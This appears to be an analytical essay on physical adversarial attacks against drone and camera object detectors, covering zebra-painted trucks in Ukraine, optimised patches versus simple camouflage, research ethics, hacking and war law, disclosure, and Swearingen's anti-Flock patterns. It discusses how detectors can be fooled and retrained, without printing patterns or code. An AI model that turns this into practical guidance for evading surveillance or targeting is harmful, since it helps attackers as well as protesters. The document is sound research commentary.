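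The purpose of the zebra paint on Russian trucks is better documented than that of the tyres. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that pro-Russian bloggers who posted the pictures said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. Ukraine was then using drones such as the American-made Hornet to attack supply trucks far behind the front.

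The evidence on whether the paint works is expert opinion. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told the broadcaster RFE/RL that it may be more effective than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the pictures the software was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from the drone's database would affect its detector. Kolesnyk, an officer on the Ukrainian side, told UNITED24 Media that the stripes would not prevent strikes at all, but he would have reason to say this even if they did.

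These views concern different stages of an attack, so they conflict less than they appear to. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. RFE/RL also describes reports that a Hornet operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies to it by itself. Stripes can hardly deceive an operator who is already looking at the truck. They might still help earlier, if one person oversees several drones and looks mainly at what the software flags. They would do less against a thermal camera. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express as saying that an operator using such a camera might not notice the stripes.

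There are no published measurements here either. Vesti.bg mentions that Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but the stripes had barely appeared that month. A later count of striped trucks among the wrecks wouldn't be enough without the number of striped and ordinary trucks that drones flew over. Even then, the comparison could mislead if commanders painted the trucks that used the most dangerous roads.

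### Unfamiliar paint against an optimised pattern

Stripes and patches may both lower a detector's score, but only patches have to be optimised using the detector or a similar model. A detector relies on the colours, textures and outlines in its training pictures, and it may give a low score to a truck that lacks them. A painter therefore only has to guess what those pictures looked like, and for Russian trucks it is easy to guess dark green paint and perhaps a "Z".

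Painted stripes may even carry over better from one detector to another than patches, whose effect on other families of detector is erratic. If every developer trained on pictures of green trucks, stripes could confuse all their detectors, whatever the design of the network. No published test confirms this for trucks seen from above.

In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested a crude change on a model for reading handwritten digits that its developers had trained to withstand small alterations. They drew a line across each picture at a random angle. Without knowing the model's parameters or training data, an attacker needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a single line would work only about 11 per cent of the time. Their attacker could see the model's answer and try again, whereas a truck crew has to settle on one paint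 job without seeing how the detector responds.

The detector's owner can respond to the paint by retraining. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack that doesn't depend on the owner's model produces inputs that the owner can collect and train on. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the owner would need thousands of images of dazzle paint, after which the Russians could change the scheme and the cycle would start again. Retraining could even leave the trucks worse off, because, as The War Zone notes, a drone could learn to detect the stripes, which look like nothing else on the battlefield.

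The outcome depends on who is faster. Suppose the owner takes *r* days to retrain and the fleet adopts a new pattern every *p* days. If every new pattern works until the owner has retrained, the paint works for a share of the time equal to

$$\min\left(1, \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

Moore gave six months as an example of slow retraining, and at that speed a fleet that repainted monthly would always be ahead. If retraining took a week, the fleet would be protected less than a quarter of the time. Even that is probably an overestimate, because a detector that has learned several striped schemes may recognise the next one. But the detector's owner can't simply teach it to accept any colour scheme. De Cubber warned that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't start to report school buses.

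A universal patch is just as vulnerable to retraining as a painted disguise. But an attacker with access to the retrained detector can optimise a new patch against it, while a painter has to guess again. If an optimised patch is worth having only because of this access, it is mainly useful to the few attackers who can keep obtaining the owner's latest model.

### The comparison that nobody has made

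A size-matched control doesn't show whether an attacker should bother with an optimised pattern, because nobody limits the attacker to sheets of the same size. For that, the patch has to compete with the best simple disguise that the same attacker could use. If $m_{\text{patch}}$ is the share of vehicles missed with the patch and $m_j$ the share missed with simple disguise *j*, the patch's advantage is

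$$m_{\text{patch}} - \max_j m_j$$

In this invented example, a detector looks for 100 trucks under each disguise.

| Disguise | Trucks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20 |
| Optimised patch on the roof | 45 |
| Stripes over the whole truck | 50 |

The patch has a net success of 25 percentage points over its control, which would be enough for a publishable paper. But it does 5 points worse than stripes, so a crew with white paint and a few hours to apply it would have no reason to use the patch.

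A real trial could fly a drone over the same parked vehicle under each disguise, including a net and a tarpaulin, and run several detectors on the pictures. At least one should be a detector that the patch's designers have never had access to, since the main argument for paint is that it doesn't require access. The trial should also record how long each disguise takes to apply and remove, then repeat the test after retraining the detectors on pictures of every disguise. Without retraining, the trial would overstate how well both stripes and patches would work after a few weeks of use.

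The disguises should also be tested against whatever might look for them, including people. Van Etten scored each patch by whichever was easier to detect, the vehicle or the patch itself, and the same rule would suit stripes and nets. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) asked volunteers which vehicle patterns best matched the surroundings, but it compared its own patterns only with those of other attack methods. The questionnaire could easily have included a truck in ordinary green paint.

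## When attack research on surveillance is legitimate and useful

Whether researchers should study printed patches and publish the results depends on who could use those results, and against whom. This is a separate question from whether the evidence supports their claims. A study can be worth doing even if it claims too much, and other people can use an accurate study to do harm.

### What a result entitles researchers to claim

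To show that an attack is possible, researchers need only one attacker, however well equipped, to succeed under the conditions a paper describes. To call the attack likely, they also need evidence that people with the attacker's knowledge exist and would go to the trouble. To say that patches leave a surveillance system's owner worse off than nets and paint already do, they need to compare patches with these simpler disguises, which nobody has yet done.

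A rough formula helps to keep these claims apart. Let *a* be the share of the vehicles an owner is looking for that carry a patch, *s* the share of those that the detector misses because of it, and *c* the share of these misses that no analyst, second sensor or later frame corrects. The share of wanted vehicles that the owner loses to patches is then

$$R = a\,s\,c$$

An outdoor trial estimates *s* for one kind of attacker, but not *a* or *c*. Suppose a trial finds that *s* is 0.8, and assume that *c* is 0.5. With those values, the owner loses 4 in 10,000 wanted vehicles if one in a thousand carries a patch, and 20 in 100 trucks if an army puts patches on half of them.

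Du and colleagues call physical attacks a "realistic threat", which is a claim about *R* based on evidence about *s*. They mention ways for attackers to get a full copy of the detector, which makes such attackers conceivable but doesn't show how common they are.

A paper can also go beyond its evidence when it dismisses a threat. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* concludes in its abstract only that the threat "may be overstated", but its impact statement calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". Its introduction concludes that there is no serious threat, a few lines after warning that the experiments were not comprehensive and that some evaluations were qualitative. The trial supports only the abstract's claim. Both groups could have avoided the problem by limiting their claims to the attacker and the conditions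 they had tested.

Shrestha and colleagues are a good model of restraint. In their 21 pairs of photographs of model cars, the decal lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 0.024, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.001 to 0.067. Because that interval excludes zero, the result could have been reported as a small but significant physical effect. But one of the seven camera positions, with an average fall of 0.150, accounted for nearly all of it, and without that position the average was 0.003. They report an anomaly rather than an effect. They also label their pictures of successful attacks as selected samples that don't show how often attacks succeed.

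### What a complete statement contains

A claim about a threat to surveillance, rather than about a detector, needs six things. The example in the last column is invented.

| Element | What the paper should state | Example: a patch on a supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible attacker | Who wants this outcome, and why | A supply unit whose trucks enemy drones attack by day |
| Obtainable knowledge | What the attacker knows and how they could learn it | The family of detector, from a crashed drone, but not the latest parameters |
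| Feasible action | What the attacker can make, place and keep in place | One 1.2 m sheet on the cab roof, which the crew can replace |
| Controls | What plain and random sheets of the same size do | Both kinds, printed and filmed on the same flight |
| Simpler means | What the same people could do without an optimised pattern | Paint, nets, or driving at night |
| Other checks | What else examines the vehicle before anyone acts | A thermal camera and an operator who confirms each target |

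Leaving out any of these usually makes the threat look bigger. If a paper doesn't describe the other checks, for instance, it counts every missed detection as a missed truck. Hartnett and colleagues, unusually, cover simpler means in their threat model, stating that a successful patch should do better than a print-out of some other object or texture.

A paper that reports a failed attack also needs evidence that the attack was competent. The researchers could show that the optimisation made progress and that the same pattern works in stored images at the size it will have in the camera's picture. Without this evidence, a mistake in the attack looks like a strength of the detector.

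Academic groups can rarely complete the whole table because they don't know what else a police force or an army does with its detections. They can say so and limit their claim to the detector.

### The case for publishing

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three common reasons for testing models against attacks. Real adversaries may exploit a weakness, developers want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, and failures show how far machine learning still is from human abilities.

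Attack research is useful for finding worst-case failures even if nobody prints a patch. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. An optimiser searches for failures directly, so it can find a pattern that years of ordinary flights might not reveal.

Defenders also need attacked images for adversarial training. The research helps buyers too, since a small police force choosing a detector probably can't run attack tests itself and would otherwise have to rely on the seller's claims.

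An army with its own laboratory could run these tests privately, without teaching anyone else how to carry out the attack. That is a fair objection to publishing them, but private testing doesn't help a small police force. Another objection is harder to answer: most published aerial studies attack old detectors that the researchers trained themselves, so a buyer learns little about the products on sale. The case for publishing is strongest for tests of current products and for test methods that a buyer can write into a contract.

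### When the "attacker" is a protester

Security papers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that this person could be a pro-democracy protester. They quote the announcement of a US military research programme which said that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be deceiving it. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against masks works against both.

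One argument for this research is that people under surveillance often have no say in how a system works and no way to opt out. The law may not protect them either. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) presents its attack as a form of privacy protection, on the grounds that most countries lack effective rules for AI surveillance. The people who run these systems also sometimes misuse them. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, reports that American police officers have been caught using a network of roadside cameras for stalking.

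On this view, defence research also needs justifying. A detector that withstands patches helps whoever owns it, including a government tracking dissidents. Albert and colleagues want companies to screen customers by their human-rights records and, where human rights are at risk, to refuse to strengthen a system against people resisting it. They admit that such voluntary measures have had limited success against the misuse of commercial spyware.

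One difficulty, which they describe themselves, is an arms race. Protesters cover their faces, and the state buys software that works on covered faces. The protesters then try adversarial clothing and glasses, and the state starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters may end up under closer surveillance than at the start.

An unreliable disguise can also hurt the person who trusts it. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, report that advocates had approached several of them about using adversarial techniques in dangerous situations. The researchers considered the existing attacks not yet ready for such use.

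The argument also applies only partly to aerial detection. Its main example is face recognition, which identifies people, whereas a patch on a car's roof only hides the car's presence. Hiding a car could still matter to someone whose home the authorities are watching unlawfully, or where police use drones to estimate the size of a gathering. The argument seems a good reason to study patches and test them honestly, but a weaker reason to distribute them.

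### The case for restraint

Patch research is dual-use: the same results can serve legitimate and harmful ends. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news report on patterns that defeat surveillance cameras, says that people could use the patterns to attend a demonstration without leaving a record, and that criminals or hostile groups could use them to approach a sensitive site.

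False detections could do worse damage than missed ones. If a military system treats detections as possible targets, a pattern that makes it falsely report an armoured vehicle could endanger the people nearby. An armed group could deliberately place such a pattern beside a civilian building, or somebody might copy one without knowing what it does. There is no documented case of either, and a careful human check should prevent the worst outcome. But deaths from an air strike can't be reversed the way an error in a traffic count can, so even a small probability deserves some weight.

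The usual defense of publishing this research is that the method has been public since 2017, so another paper adds little. Criminals can already hide things under a tarpaulin without reading the research. If a weapon system would fire on an unverified detection, the system is the main danger, and its owner should be told about the weakness as soon as possible.

The case for publishing is stronger for general findings, such as the result that patches lose their effect with height, than for a ready-to-print pattern that defeats a current product or a program that makes such patterns to order. These patterns and programs save an attacker much of the work, so it makes sense to publish most findings but be more careful with patterns and tools.

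### The people in the pictures and the people in the tests

In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert and colleagues examined seven papers on hats, clothing and glasses meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. None discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval, although Albert and colleagues point out that US law requires researchers to consult a review board about work on human subjects. One paper considered possible harm to participants, because its method involved shining infrared light at their faces.

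Six of the seven papers tested only 25 people in total, and two of those six tested one person each. The seventh paper's sample size is unknown. At 95 per cent confidence, an attack that works on all five people tested could have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, and one that works on the only person tested could have a rate as low as 5 per cent. Even these figures assume that the participants are a random sample of the people who might wear the item, but many were the researchers themselves or their colleagues.

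The number of different vehicles and flights matters in the same way for aerial work, but the people at risk are different. A drone over a car park films passers-by who never agreed to take part. Their faces may be too small to recognise, but a picture with a date and place can still show whose car was parked outside a clinic, and releasing the footage makes that record public. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by filming on private land, as Hartnett and colleagues did, or by removing other people's cars from the images before release.

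Flights can need official approval too, as in Du and colleagues' trial. A simulator avoids both problems, which is another point in its favour.

Conference rules cover only some of this. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert and colleagues reported that, as of 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked for a broader-impact statement, and the privacy conference PETS required researchers to acknowledge the limits of their work for particular groups of people. They believed that impact statements rarely reflected much thought. Conferences revise their rules from year to year, and researchers can't ask for consent after the flight, so they need to check the current rules before they start.

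An accurate ethics statement can still leave out the main issue, which is potential misuse. In their September 2026 statement, Shrestha and colleagues say that the study involved no human participants, personal data or animals, and that the photography took place on private property. The statement doesn't discuss misuse, although the paper's repository contains every optimised patch.

### Legal risks to researchers

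The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) asked how it applies to a paying customer who attacks an online image-recognition service. Two provisions matter most. One covers obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. The other covers intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code or commands.

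Siva Kumar and colleagues think evasion attacks, which include patches, are unlikely to violate either provision. The customer submits a picture and gets a wrong answer, without bypassing any barrier or damaging anything. Copying the model through repeated queries is riskier, because terms of service often forbid reverse engineering. At the time, four federal appeals courts treated a breach of such terms as a possible crime and three did not.

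In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court chose the narrower reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had expected. Under that reading, using permitted access for an improper purpose is not in itself a crime. The Court left open whether the limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, quote a 2022 policy under which the US Justice Department does not prosecute good-faith security research. The policy helps, but it binds only prosecutors, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets private parties sue over their losses. Xiao, Sellars and colleagues (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, think researchers still face risks from hacking law, copyright law and terms of service, but now understand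 those risks better, and that some have eased considerably.

Someone who drives a patched car past a camera sends no data to the computer, so hacking law probably matters less to them than to someone who uses an online service. Preparing the patch may carry more legal risk than driving the car, because extracting a model from a drone can mean bypassing software locks that copyright law protects, and testing patterns on an online service is subject to that service's terms.

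Traffic law can matter too. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* explains that Czech law doesn't directly ban a patterned wrap on a car, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days and keep the number plate readable. Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* suggests that authorities may want to ban such wraps because they could help criminals.

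Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that legal threats can also deter honest researchers, who read the terms of service and may drop a project, while criminals ignore the terms.

### Telling the manufacturer and releasing the pattern

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the manufacturer first and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. Delaying publication helps less with printed patches, because retraining a detector on one pattern may not stop the next. Early notice is still worthwhile, since the manufacturer can warn customers not to rely on the detector alone.

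The case for advance notice also depends on the assumption that the manufacturer's interests deserve protection. Someone who believes that a camera network is unlawful will think that warning its maker helps the wrong side. They could reasonably publish the weakness without notice, or tell a court or a data-protection regulator instead.

Researchers also have to decide what to release. Du and colleagues published their code and data in the hope of encouraging work on more robust detectors. Publishing code also lets other people find errors much more easily than they could from a description of it. Shrestha and colleagues found four errors while building their pipeline for the physical test, each of which produced a plausible wrong number instead of a warning.

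Owners can retrain their detectors on a published pattern, so it mainly endangers those who don't. But Srugim points out that updating millions of installed cameras would be complicated and expensive. Optimisation code stays useful to attackers for longer. A sensible compromise would be to release the photographs, controls and scoring code that others need to check a result, and to share patterns for current products only with researchers who ask and can explain how they would use them.

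### Camouflage, decoys and perfidy

The law of armed conflict permits most military deception. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation among lawful ruses. Such ruses have long been lawful under customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, a narrower kind of deception. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives examples such as pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.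 According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a military training text, the article bans perfidy only when it leads to death, injury or capture.

A patch that lowers a detector's score for a truck is camouflage. Like striped paint and painted bombers, it is a lawful ruse because it creates no false belief about legal protection.

A pattern that makes a detector label an armed truck as an ambulance is a harder case. If an operator reads the label and holds fire, and the crew uses the pause to get close and kill, the act looks perfidious. If software makes the decision alone, it's less clear whether anyone has deceived "an adversary" in the sense of Article 37. If the truck only delivers supplies and leaves, nobody has died through the deception, so the article doesn't apply. Painting a real red cross on the truck would be illegal in any case, because separate rules cover the protective emblems.

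Case Matrix Network, which publishes material on international criminal law, notes that there is no international case law on the corresponding war crime and that the statute of the International Criminal Court covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture. The US military's manual, which CCDCOE quotes, likewise suggests that such deception may be lawful when the purpose is to capture enemy personnel.

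A ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule of the law of war. An army that used a pattern to make civilian buses look like military trucks to a detector would expose civilians to attack, and would very probably break the rules that protect them, whether or not the deception counted as perfidy. The law of war applies to the parties to an armed conflict, so it doesn't decide whether a driver may hide from a police drone or whether a university should publish a pattern.

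### A defence laboratory tests its own detector

A defence ministry's laboratory that attacks the detector on the ministry's own drones is in the best position to describe the threat fully. It has permission and a full copy of the model, knows the threshold and the other sensors, and can ask real analysts to search the pictures. It needs to tell only the ministry about the flaw.

The main risk is a false sense of security, because a laboratory that helped build the detector has little reason to look hard for a better attack. Results from a separate team with its own budget would be more believable.

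Most of the results will rightly stay secret, so other owners won't benefit. The laboratory could repeat the work on a public detector and publish those results, much as Adhikari and colleagues did with a publicly available model. If the ministry later passes the hardened detector to the police for use at demonstrations, the civil-liberties objection also applies to the defence work.

### Academics test a commercial drone

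Xie and colleagues bought three drones and attacked them with printed umbrellas. Researchers who attack their own drones, with their own team members holding the umbrella, don't need anyone else's permission for the attack, though they may need it for the flight. They do need a site where a falling drone can't hit a passer-by.

The research has a defensible purpose. Xie and colleagues point out that law enforcement and border control use drones of this kind, but so do stalkers, so the umbrella could protect a victim or help someone bring down a police drone. Ten flights with each of three models support the claim that the attack is possible against these products, but don't show that it is common or that it works better than going indoors.

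The manufacturer can update drones that customers already own, so a group in this position should notify it before publishing. Xie and colleagues made their code and videos public. The videos are useful to buyers and of little help to attackers, but the code helps both, so there is a stronger case for delaying its release until the manufacturer has had a chance to respond.

### An activist publishes a pattern

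Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock Safety. Flock's cameras read number plates and record a car's make, colour and visible damage. In August 2026, Swearingen told the hacker conference DEF CON that the software had not detected a vehicle. Because the camera was at the roadside, the test provides no evidence about aerial detection, but the same questions about conduct apply.

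His motive fits the civil-liberties argument well. According to Srugim, he stayed away from a protest because he feared cameras would identify the people there, and he describes the patterns as a way to opt out of surveillance.

The evidence is much weaker than the publicity suggests. Bitdefender, a security company, reports that he ran 31 million tests. Srugim writes that his system fooled all eleven open-source detection algorithms he tried. Centrum.cz calls these eleven production models and reports the project's own admission that no single pattern reliably fools all of them. These reports are consistent if different patterns fooled different models, but someone in a patterned hoodie wears only one pattern and doesn't know which model the surveillance system uses.

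Centrum.cz points out that the public physical evidence is one test on one camera, without an independent audit, raw logs or a complete video. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. A second drive with an ordinary loud wrap would have shown whether the optimised pattern mattered. The wrap also would not hide the car from a person watching the recording.

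Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't retrain on them. This makes sense if the aim is to protect users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the patterns work. He could let an independent tester try them in confidence and publish only the success rates.

Such checks matter because he is selling clothing. Centrum.cz reports that his campaign had raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such products are mostly "security theater", because without serious testing there is no reason to trust them. A commentator Schneier quotes replies that the clothes are a visible sign of resistance even when they don't work perfectly. That is a fair reason to wear them, provided the wearer doesn't also expect to avoid detection.

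The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* describes an earlier project that promised less. The designer Kate Rose made clothes that feed false readings to number-plate readers, which readily pick up junk such as picket fences. The clothes don't have to hide the wearer, who is therefore in less danger if they fail. A protester who relies on one of Swearingen's patterns to stay out of a police database has much more to lose, and so far Swearingen can fairly tell buyers only that one pattern apparently worked once against one camera.
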